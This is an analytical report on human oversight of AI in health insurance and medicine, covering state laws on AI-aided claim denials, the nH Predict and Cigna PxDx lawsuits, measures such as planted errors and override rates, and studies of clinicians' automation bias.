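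The Arizona law never mentions AI. According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, an earlier version would have banned insurers from using AI to deny claims on medical grounds. The final wording still lets software draft the denial, but it covers more than AI, because it applies equally to a recommendation from a junior nurse or an outside contractor. The law is weak in that it doesn't list what the medical director must read. If she opened each draft, found the reasoning plausible and signed, the insurer would say she had used her judgment. "Independent" ought to mean that she reached the conclusion from the patient's evidence, but a court may have to settle that.

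Utah's law uses similar words, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). By contrast, PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* describes an Oklahoma proposal that would require human review but not necessarily independent human judgment.

Texas has the wording that sounds toughest and is hardest to apply. The Texas Legislature began in 2025 with a bill that banned AI only as the "sole basis" of a denial. A stricter Senate version, *S.B. No. 815*, would have stopped insurers from using an automated system "in any way" to suggest, recommend or assist in making one. The Legislature dropped those words from the final law but kept a ban on using such a system to "make, wholly or partly," an adverse determination.

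An insurer could argue that drafting is now allowed, because lawmakers considered a ban on suggestions and removed it. But the word "partly" has to cover something, and if the software chose the outcome and wrote the reasons, and the physician only clicked, it is hard to see what part of the decision she made. This second reading seems better for this batch, but that is much less obvious for a physician who studies the record and then agrees with the draft.

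Two other phrases protect patients less than they seem to. In Maryland, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care, a ban that the Maryland General Assembly reprinted as current law in a 2026 bill. An insurer would argue that its physician denied the scans and the software only prepared the paperwork. The patient would have a better argument under another clause, which bars software from replacing the provider's role in the process. In Georgia, AI may not supersede the judgment of the clinical peer who takes part in the review, but that ban hardly applies when the peer agrees with everything the AI drafts.

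California and Arizona most clearly forbid a reviewer from signing denials in a batch, because their laws describe what the reviewer has to do. The other states' laws mostly limit what the software may do. Even in California and Arizona, a regulator needs to know how the reviewer spent her time. Texas and Nebraska let regulators audit an insurer's automated systems at any time. Maryland's insurers must report whether they used AI in denials, and Washington's must report what percentage of their denials AI aided. That percentage wouldn't show whether anyone opened a patient's record, which was the main question in the controversy over how quickly Cigna's doctors signed denials.

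### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known court case on this subject concerns a promise in an insurance contract. In November 2023, Medicare Advantage members and the estates of members who had died sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota, accusing them of using a tool called nH Predict to cut off care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. The tool compares a patient in a skilled nursing facility with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies knew the tool had a 90 percent error rate.

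In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the judge could examine whether it had done so without deciding whether anyone was entitled to more care. The accuracy of nH Predict is therefore now less important to the case than who made the decisions, because UnitedHealth would be in breach if the tool had taken the physicians' place, even if it was always right.

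In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that only physicians at naviHealth can deny care for lack of medical necessity, and that they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the nH Predict tool. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it, and they refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians. A spokesperson told Becker's that the tool only helps families and facilities plan for a patient's needs, and that the lawsuit "has no merit".

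According to the same memorandum, care coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although the coordinator makes the final choice of date. If the tool predicts a stay of 14 days, a coordinator might schedule a review for around day 14 when she would otherwise have waited another week. This complicates the defence, because the physician could then make an independent decision about a case that came to her because of the tool. None of the wordings tested on the MRI batch clearly covers this influence, though the rejected Texas Senate version, which banned assisting "in any way", might have covered it.

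In March 2026, the court ordered the companies to hand over documents on how they developed and used nH Predict, on performance evaluations and pay for care coordinators and medical directors, and on UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board. It did not order them to produce the tool's source code or data. The evaluation and pay records could be the most revealing, because an employee under pressure to match the tool's predictions might follow them even when company policy left the decision to her.

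The plaintiffs also have to prove a loss. One theory in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) is that members overpaid for their insurance, because they would have paid less had they known that software was replacing the promised review. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let it add that defence and told the parties to propose later deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

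No court has yet decided whether nH Predict denied anyone care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and had the case ready for trial around December 2027. Both dates were set before the September extension.

### Where federal law overrides the states

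No act of Congress overrides all the state laws on insurers' use of AI, but older federal laws keep those laws from applying to many patients. Silverboard and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Congress had yet to pass significant legislation on AI in health care.

The Medicare Act is one limit on state law, as the Minnesota plaintiffs found. RISE explains that state insurance laws generally apply to state-regulated commercial plans and Medicaid managed care, while federal rules govern Medicare Advantage. California's AI rules apply to Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, only if the state gets any federal approvals it needs.

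The other is ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, which largely prevents states from regulating self-funded health plans, in which an employer pays its workers' claims itself. Illinois excludes these plans from its downcoding law. In Nebraska, a different part of LB 77, on coverage of biomarker tests, applies to self-funded plans only "to the extent not preempted by federal law".

An insurer could refuse the same scan to three neighbours in Phoenix, and each could have different rights. If the first bought her own policy, Arizona law requires the insurer's medical director to review her denial individually. The second has a Medicare Advantage plan, so the federal rule requires a suitable professional to review his. The third works for a large company that pays its employees' medical claims itself, and she probably has neither protection.

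### Why approvals need no clinician

Most of these laws do not restrict automated approvals. In Iowa, where AI may carry out the initial review, software can authorise a knee replacement without anyone's signature. Georgia's law expressly allows AI to take part in decisions.

California's law is less clear, but it probably allows automatic approvals. One sentence allows only a licensed professional to make "a determination of medical necessity", which, taken literally, would include approvals. But that sentence refers back to an older rule that restricts only who may "deny or modify" a request. The law also sets standards for the software's own "determination", which would be odd if software could never make one.

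The main argument for treating approvals and denials differently is that mistakes in each do different harm. When software wrongly approves a scan, the patient gets one she didn't need, but when it wrongly denies one, she may have to appeal while she is ill, and some patients will give up. Insurers also save money when they deny care, so they have less reason to look for wrongful denials. Requiring a physician for every denial makes denying care slower and more expensive than approving it. Nebraska goes further by treating a request as approved if the insurer misses its deadline.

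Wrong approvals can hurt people too. An unnecessary operation carries the risks of any operation, and somebody has to pay for it. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports that those two companies and four other employers sued UnitedHealth in October 2026, alleging that it improperly approved claims in health plans they fund themselves. Whether or not software approved those claims, an insurer may have little reason to catch wrong approvals when it is spending someone else's money.

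The harm to patients from a wrong denial still seems the stronger consideration, and a regulator could check a sample of approvals for errors. A less visible problem is that automatic approval could bias the review of the remaining requests. Suppose software approves 900 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 100 to a physician. The software has not issued or drafted any denials, so the insurer can truthfully report that only physicians refuse care. But the physician knows that the software did not approve these 100 requests, and automation bias could make her more likely to refuse them. Washington's reporting rule would cover these denials only if the state's insurance commissioner counts them as "aided" by AI.

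## How does meaningful oversight differ from nominal sign-off?

Doctors at the US insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents reviewed by ProPublica. Its March 2023 article, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, also reported that one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At a minute per claim, that would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

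Nominal sign-off is human approval given without the time, information, skill or authority to reject the output. Oversight is meaningful when the people doing it can find errors and their intervention changes the outcome. Both appear in the files as a doctor's name on a decision, so a regulator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### How Cigna's doctors reviewed claims

The doctors used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared the billing code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If the codes matched, Cigna paid. If they didn't, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. The directors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files, according to former employees interviewed by ProPublica, one of whom said it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at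 a time".

One denial was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. A director who saw only the codes could not have known what the record contained. But the second doctor, whose letter referred to the records, still reached the wrong answer, so access to the file does not guarantee a good review.

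Patients sued in California in July 2023. Three days later, Cigna (2023) issued a press release that described PxDx as a way to pay clinicians faster for a small number of fairly cheap procedures. *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* says that Cigna uses PxDx for about 50 tests and procedures and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through it. According to Cigna, nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment, and a doctor can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with a different diagnosis code. The company calls PxDx simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms or AI.

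Some of this correction is fair, because refusing to pay for a blood test that a patient has already had does less harm than refusing an operation. But the 94 percent figure is not evidence that the other 6 percent of decisions were right, and directors reviewed only those. It also matters little whether PxDx counts as AI, because a lookup table can be wrong about a patient too, and a doctor who signs without looking will miss the error.

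Cigna gave a fuller defence in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It said directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial. It also said they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. The company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another.

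Even with this defence, the director contributes no medical judgment if the codes and the policy are enough to decide whether a test was necessary. She is repeating a comparison the software has already made, though she might catch an error in the matching. If they aren't enough, because a patient's history can justify a test that his diagnosis code does not, she needed to read the patient's file.

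### The lawsuit

The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because the patients themselves alleged that doctors used an algorithm to deny claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. Judge Dale Drozd held that this wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He reached the same conclusion about a California law that reserves such denials for licensed professionals, and added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

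At this stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The judge therefore ruled on whether the alleged conduct would be unlawful, without deciding what Cigna's directors actually did. He dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found no real dispute that Cigna had handled three of the six patients' claims without using PxDx. The remaining patients can still ask him to order Cigna to change how it reviews claims, but even if they prove that no doctor considered their cases, they may not get their tests paid for.

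In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether some services are medically necessary. The company could reply that "the process" includes the director's review, so the admission doesn't settle who made the decisions. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed 29 October as the date for the patients to ask to represent other members, and the judge had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. Another group of patients is suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut.

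### Four clinicians who cannot oversee

Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine" it is. By that definition, the directors were gates if no PxDx denial took effect until a director submitted it. A person can therefore be a gate without being an overseer.

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, an effective overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, epistemic access (knowledge of the relevant facts), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An overseer can lack any one of these while having the other three.

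A radiologist on a night shift notices that the CT software has put a drowsy patient near the bottom of the queue. She is wide awake, knows the scan is urgent and wants to read it next. But she lacks causal power, because the reading system opens scans only in the order the software sets, and nobody on duty can change that order. Even if the patient has a bleed, the hospital's records will show that a specialist was watching the whole time.

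A physician at an insurer has an afternoon to review ten proposed denials and full authority to reverse any of them. For one of them, her screen shows the surgeon's request for an MRI scan, a diagnosis code and the software's recommendation, but not the surgeon's letter, which mentions that the patient had a tumour removed two years ago. She lacks epistemic access, meaning the information she needs to judge the recommendation, and more time would not help her.

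Self-control is the ability to act on one's own judgment and intentions. A radiologist in the eleventh hour of her shift may lack it even if she has the images, the authority and a sincere wish to check every scan. Her attention keeps slipping, and she has started to pass scans the AI has not flagged after a glance, although she understands automation bias well.

The last clinician is a medical director who is rested, sees the full record and can overturn the software, but her intentions don't fit the role because she wants above all to clear her list. According to ProPublica, Cigna's directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna says its directors have no incentive to deny claims. Both could be true, but if accepting the software's denial is the quickest way to clear a case, pressure to work fast has much the same effect as an incentive to deny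 claims.

These four people need different remedies: permission to reorder the queue, a better screen, a shorter shift and a different scorecard. A hospital or insurer that sent them all on a course about automation bias could record that it had trained them, but it would have fixed almost none of these problems.

ProPublica reported that the PxDx directors never opened the file, so they mainly lacked epistemic access. Time is harder to place on the list. A director who must clear 3,000 cases in a working day in practice lacks access to the facts, even if every record is one click away.

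### How much should an overseer achieve?

All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each an overseer needs depends on what she is supposed to achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effectiveness: handover, error detection and synergy.

In a handover, the overseer must know enough about the situation to take control safely. Suppose an insurer's software can't read a handwritten record and passes the request to a physician. She needs the record and practice in deciding such requests without a recommendation. She does not have to be suspicious of the software, because it has already indicated that it can't read the record.

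Error detection is harder because the software gives no such signal. Gaube and colleagues say that success depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Even a skilled physician will fail if nothing she can see reveals the mistake.

Synergy, in which the physician and the software together outperform either one alone, also requires the physician to leave correct outputs unchanged. Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 requests wrong. The physician corrects 20 of those errors but also reverses 30 correct decisions, which raises the total number of errors to 60. Patients as a group would have been better off without her review, but an insurer that reported only the 20 corrections would make it look valuable.

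### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Baum and Laux write that Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts "solely" automated decisions, is widely read as requiring a human in the loop. If that were the whole test, nominal sign-off, such as a director's click, would be enough to avoid the restriction.

Baum and Laux report a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use when deciding whether to do business with someone. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Involving a person later in the process therefore doesn't always mean that the person made the decision.

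The reasoning could matter in health care. Suppose software scores patients from 0 to 100 for ten places in a rehabilitation clinic, and a committee signs the admissions but has never departed from the ranking. A patient who ranked eleventh could argue that the software made the decision when it produced the scores. Her argument would be weaker if the committee read every file and often changed the order. Baum and Laux warn that their distinction between gates and switches doesn't settle whether a score, ranking or recommendation legally counts as a "decision".

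The committee could pass the GDPR test without overseeing the software. If it ignored the scores and judged every patient from her file, no admission would be solely automated. But nobody would notice if the scores had become useless for patients over 80, and another clinic that trusted the same software would get no warning.

### Time, overrides and appeals

The AI Act sets no minimum for how well oversight must work, so a hospital or insurer that wants to know whether its oversight works has to choose its own measurements. The easiest measurement to collect is the time a reviewer spends on each case, and it is most useful as a lower limit. If nobody can open a record and read the reason for a denial in less than 30 seconds, any review shorter than that was nominal.

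An average review time can hide rushed reviews. A physician who spends five seconds on each of 90 cases and a little over nine minutes on each of another 10 averages one minute per case. An auditor should look at how the times are distributed and at how many decisions the physician submitted in one click. A long review time is weak evidence of careful review, since a record can stay open while the reviewer answers email.

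Another common figure is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. The rate alone does not show whether oversight is meaningful, because it does not measure how often the software was wrong. A rate of 2 percent, or 20 overrides in 1,000 cases, could mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping the outputs or that the software is excellent.

| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Largest share that 20 overrides could have corrected | Errors left, at best |
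|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 0 |
| 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 200 | 10% | 180 |

Even these figures are a best case, since they assume that every override was right. A target for overrides would make matters worse, because a physician told to override 5 percent of decisions could pick them at random.

Appeals also leave the share of wrong denials largely unknown. In a later article on Cigna, ProPublica reported figures cited by Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a congressional committee examining the company. Members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of prior authorization, and about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore overturned about 16 percent of all denials, but nobody tested the four fifths that were not appealed. If all of those would have survived an appeal, the share of wrong denials is about 16 percent, and if none would have, it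 is about 96 percent. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, since patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

Those figures concern approvals before treatment, not PxDx. For PxDx, Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 percent of people would appeal, so appeals would reveal even less about the quality of the directors' work.

### Planted errors

A more direct method is for the hospital or insurer to plant outputs it knows to be wrong among the real ones and measure what share of them the reviewers catch.

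Suppose an insurer plants 50 wrong denials over three months and its physicians catch 20. The detection rate is 20/50, or 40 percent. With only 50 trials, though, chance could have moved the result a good deal. The usual approximation for a 95 percent interval is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 50) = 0.40 ± 0.14,

or about 26 to 54 percent. If the insurer had promised a regulator that its physicians would catch at least half of all errors, this test would not prove that it had broken the promise, because 50 percent lies inside the interval. It could halve the width of the interval by planting 200 errors instead of 50.

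The result also makes it possible to estimate the software's error rate from the override rate. If physicians catch 40 percent of errors and never reverse a correct output, a 2 percent override rate means the software is wrong in about 5 percent of cases. Of every 1,000 outputs, about 50 would be wrong, and physicians would catch 20 of those and miss 30. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, the software's error rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 8 percent.

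This calculation depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. An insurer that wanted a flattering result could plant obvious errors, such as denials with the wrong patient name on the file. Reusing real mistakes found through appeals or audits is fairer, though these may be easier to spot than the mistakes nobody found. Planting too many errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual.

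The insurer must also stop every planted denial before it reaches a patient. That is simple when a letter goes out the next morning, but much harder in an emergency department, where a planted flag on a real scan could send a doctor to the wrong patient first. Testing staff there on old cases in a separate session would be safer, although they would know they were being tested. With either method, the insurer should include some correct outputs and count how many the reviewers wrongly reverse, because otherwise a physician could score 100 percent by rejecting everything.

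### Checklists and experiments

The short position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses how authorities should test compliance with Article 14. It describes options ranging from checklists to experiments. The paper contains no data of its own, but it explains the trade-off clearly.

An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and that there is a stop button. This check is quick, and small companies can afford it. But the list could grow indefinitely, with items on the overseer's skills or the longest time she may work without a break, and a company could satisfy every item without reducing any risk.

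In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers measured whether they detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the outputs that needed it. Researchers could also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a flag. An experiment would provide far better evidence, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and one hospital's results may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often the experiment would have to be repeated, perhaps after each software update or change of staff.

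Some duties are hard to assess with either method. Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so an experimenter may have no agreed right answer for scoring the results. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company explains its choices only afterward.

They suggest using a checklist, then running an experiment if the checklist gives no clear result. But nominal sign-off can produce a very clear result on a checklist. An auditor of PxDx could have recorded that a licensed doctor received each proposed denial, had the coverage policy available and was free to refuse, and would have had no reason to look further. It would be better to select systems for experiments by their possible harm, or at random.

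Planting errors is a reasonable compromise because it tests reviewers during their ordinary work. Reviewing 50 planted cases at three minutes each takes two and a half hours of physicians' time, plus the effort of preparing the cases. A small clinic that reviews only a few outputs a week could not collect enough cases on its own, but several clinics using the same software could pool theirs.

### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

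Green argues that oversight rules create a false sense of security because people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the rules expect of them. Such a rule can therefore do harm even when people follow it, because it offers little protection but gives an agency a way to legitimise an algorithm it ought not to use.

Cigna's PxDx process fits this description closely. The company adopted it more than a decade before ProPublica's report, and a former executive said the company's lawyers had approved it. The directors' signatures let Cigna argue in court that doctors made the decisions. Without a rule that doctors must review medical denials, Cigna would have had to defend the matching software on its merits.

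The reply to Green is that an organisation can design oversight and test whether it works. Gaube and colleagues treat its effectiveness as dependent on people, technology and organisation, including the time and resources that overseers have. They agree with much of Green's diagnosis. They warn that poor design creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm, and they accept that in some settings oversight may not be humanly possible. But some problems can be fixed, such as a radiologist being unable to reorder a queue or a physician being unable to see a surgeon's letter.

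Green's remedy is closer to this reply than his criticism suggests. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they adopt the system. Both sides therefore want tests of oversight, but they differ over what should happen when nobody has done any. Green's proposal would stop the agency from going ahead, while the AI Act lets a company sell its system without showing that overseers catch any particular share of errors. Green's rule seems better for software that can delay the treatment of a brain bleed or stop someone's care. It would be excessive for a dispute over a $350 blood test, where a check after the system is running would probably be enough.

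Cigna could have settled much of the argument about PxDx with even that modest check, by planting 50 claims whose codes didn't match but whose records plainly justified the test. Medical directors who never opened a file would have approved all 50 denials. Catching no errors in 50 attempts would put the true detection rate below about 6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Cigna would have known this within days, without patients having to learn from leaked documents how their claims were reviewed.

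## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Clinicians often miss the AI's mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians some wrong advice, much as an insurer could plant errors to test its own reviewers. In most of these experiments, clinicians did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice, and in one of them primary care doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. It is harder to tell how much the AI contributes to clinicians' errors, because they also get difficult cases wrong on their own.

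### Mammograms with wrong labels

In the best-known experiment, from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each was labeled with a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The labels supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. They made the first ten correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

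Radiologists at every level of experience picked the right category about 80 percent of the time when the AI's label was correct. When the label was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent for inexperienced radiologists and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) considers the evidence on automation bias limited by the design of the studies. The mammogram study compared correctly and wrongly labelled images, but nobody read the same images without a label, so the wrongly labelled ones might have been harder. The images the AI got wrong were harder in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, where doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 images and a made-up AI was wrong about three. They did worse on those three even before they saw the AI's advice,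 and the gap widened afterwards. The difference of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced radiologists seems too large to be explained by harder images alone, but they could account for some of it.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided the problem by having the same people read the same images with and without a real commercial product. Ten readers from the British NHS's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with the software's marks. The software had missed the cancer in 14 cases. The median reader found 71 percent of those cancers (about ten) unaided, but only 39 percent (between five and six) with the software.

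The software also marked suspicious areas in 14 cases without cancer, but these false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. They correctly cleared 39 percent of those cases with the software and 21 percent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the software. Only two did so with it, even though it displayed three marks. Those marks had low scores of 10 to 35 percent, which may have reassured the readers.

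The researchers conclude that companies should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss a false alarm. But software that marked more areas would slow readers down. They took 25 seconds over a case with no marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more. The study was small, every reader did the unaided round first, and the software was wrong in almost half of the cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

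A larger experiment found the same pattern outside radiology. Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether moisture had softened the skin around a wound. The participants made 1,338 decisions in all, first without AI and then with AI recommendations that were sometimes wrong. The paper reports that correct advice made people ten times more likely to be right, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the probability of being right rose by a smaller factor. A nurse with a 50 percent chance of being right has odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance.

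Wrong advice reduced accuracy, and the overall effect of introducing the AI was unclear. This is expected when correct and wrong advice both strongly influence people, because the overall effect then depends on how often the advice is wrong.

### Faulty advice from language models

A language model can argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis, which might make the error harder to spot than a wrong label alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

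Physicians who received only sound AI recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. It was presumably larger on the cases with flawed advice, because the second group received good advice on the other three. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

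Doctors who use AI to answer patients' messages have a different task, which is to correct replies the AI has drafted. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor addressed all four.

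Yet 90 percent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75 percent called them safe to use. A hospital that judged its oversight by asking its doctors would have concluded that the oversight was working. The simulation shows that a doctor's review is a weak safeguard against this kind of error. It can't show whether the drafts made the messages worse, because it didn't measure how many mistakes the same doctors make when they write replies themselves.

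*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports the most informative comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background and the doctor couldn't see its suggestions. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without seeing its suggestions.

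Doctors quite often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion. The AI's leading suggestion was wrong in 47 of the unaided consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 19 of those (40 percent). When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, their diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent). At the unaided rate there would have been about 21 matches, so seeing the suggestion may account for about eight of the 29. Even that is uncertain, because the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant (adjusted estimate 17 percentage points, 95 percent interval −3 to 37).

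Without the background run, all 29 matches would have looked like cases of a doctor following the AI. Some of the failures in the other experiments may also be errors the clinicians would have made without the AI.

The assistant did help overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment, the correct one was among them in 75 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62 percent without it. The benefit came from the hardest cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant, though this was an exploratory result. Doctors could not look anything up, with or without the assistant. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

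### A trial that found no copying

Evidence from real patients is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Some patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment. It took their history, suggested a diagnosis and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. Control patients went straight to the specialist, who received a report with only the patient's age and sex.

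If the specialists had been copying the chatbot, their notes on its patients should have looked different from their notes on the control patients. The researchers trained a program to tell the two sets of notes apart, and it did hardly better than guessing. They also compared histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans separately and found no significant difference.

Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each chatbot report, which may have been too little time for the reports to influence them much. But 72 of the 111 said the chatbot was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its suggested diagnoses among the most valuable features. Perhaps the suggestions mostly confirmed what the specialists already thought.

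The trial shows that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. It doesn't show that they caught its errors, because the researchers planted none, and a comparison of hundreds of notes could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor accepted a wrong diagnosis. The chatbot may also have made few errors. Its diagnoses agreed with the specialists' in two thirds of the cases examined, and most of the rest couldn't be compared because the doctor's notes contained no diagnosis.

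### Why mistakes get through

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A clinician makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as the physicians in Pakistan did. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the software did not prompt her, as the readers did when they missed cancers the software had not marked.

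Clinicians can miss an AI's mistakes because of anchoring, in which a first answer shapes the search for further evidence. Suppose an AI assistant suggests acid reflux for a patient's chest pain. The doctor asks about meals but not about recent flights, so she doesn't learn that the patient sat still for 14 hours and may have a clot in his lung. Her final diagnosis fits everything she heard, because she only asked questions that fit the AI's suggestion. An assistant that displays diagnoses while the patient is still talking can have this effect before the doctor has formed her own view.

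Marks on an image can similarly affect where people look. In cases where the software had missed a cancer, Taib and colleagues found that readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second with the software than without it (0.44 against 0.47). This difference is too small to explain such a large fall in detection, so the readers may also have judged what they saw differently. Correct marks can draw attention to the right place. The Radiological Society of North America reports a 2025 experiment in which 12 radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support.

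Checking also takes effort. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, report that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. For example, a drafted reply might tell a patient that she can take ibuprofen for her back pain. The doctor may have to open her latest kidney results to discover that this is dangerous, which takes two minutes, while sending the draft takes five seconds. A dangerous omission, such as not telling a patient to go to hospital when she should, is even harder to catch because no sentence in the draft looks wrong.

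Van Zyl cites reviews that found more automation bias when people had to decide quickly. But extra time alone doesn't solve the problem. Flawed advice still lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan, who had more than 12 minutes per case, about twice as long as the consultations in the Spanish simulation.

The last mechanism is that people are worse at spotting rare events. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that people reading medical images miss a larger share of disease as it becomes rarer. He was discussing breast cancer, which affects about 0.4 percent of women in a North American screening population. The same probably applies to software errors, since someone who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

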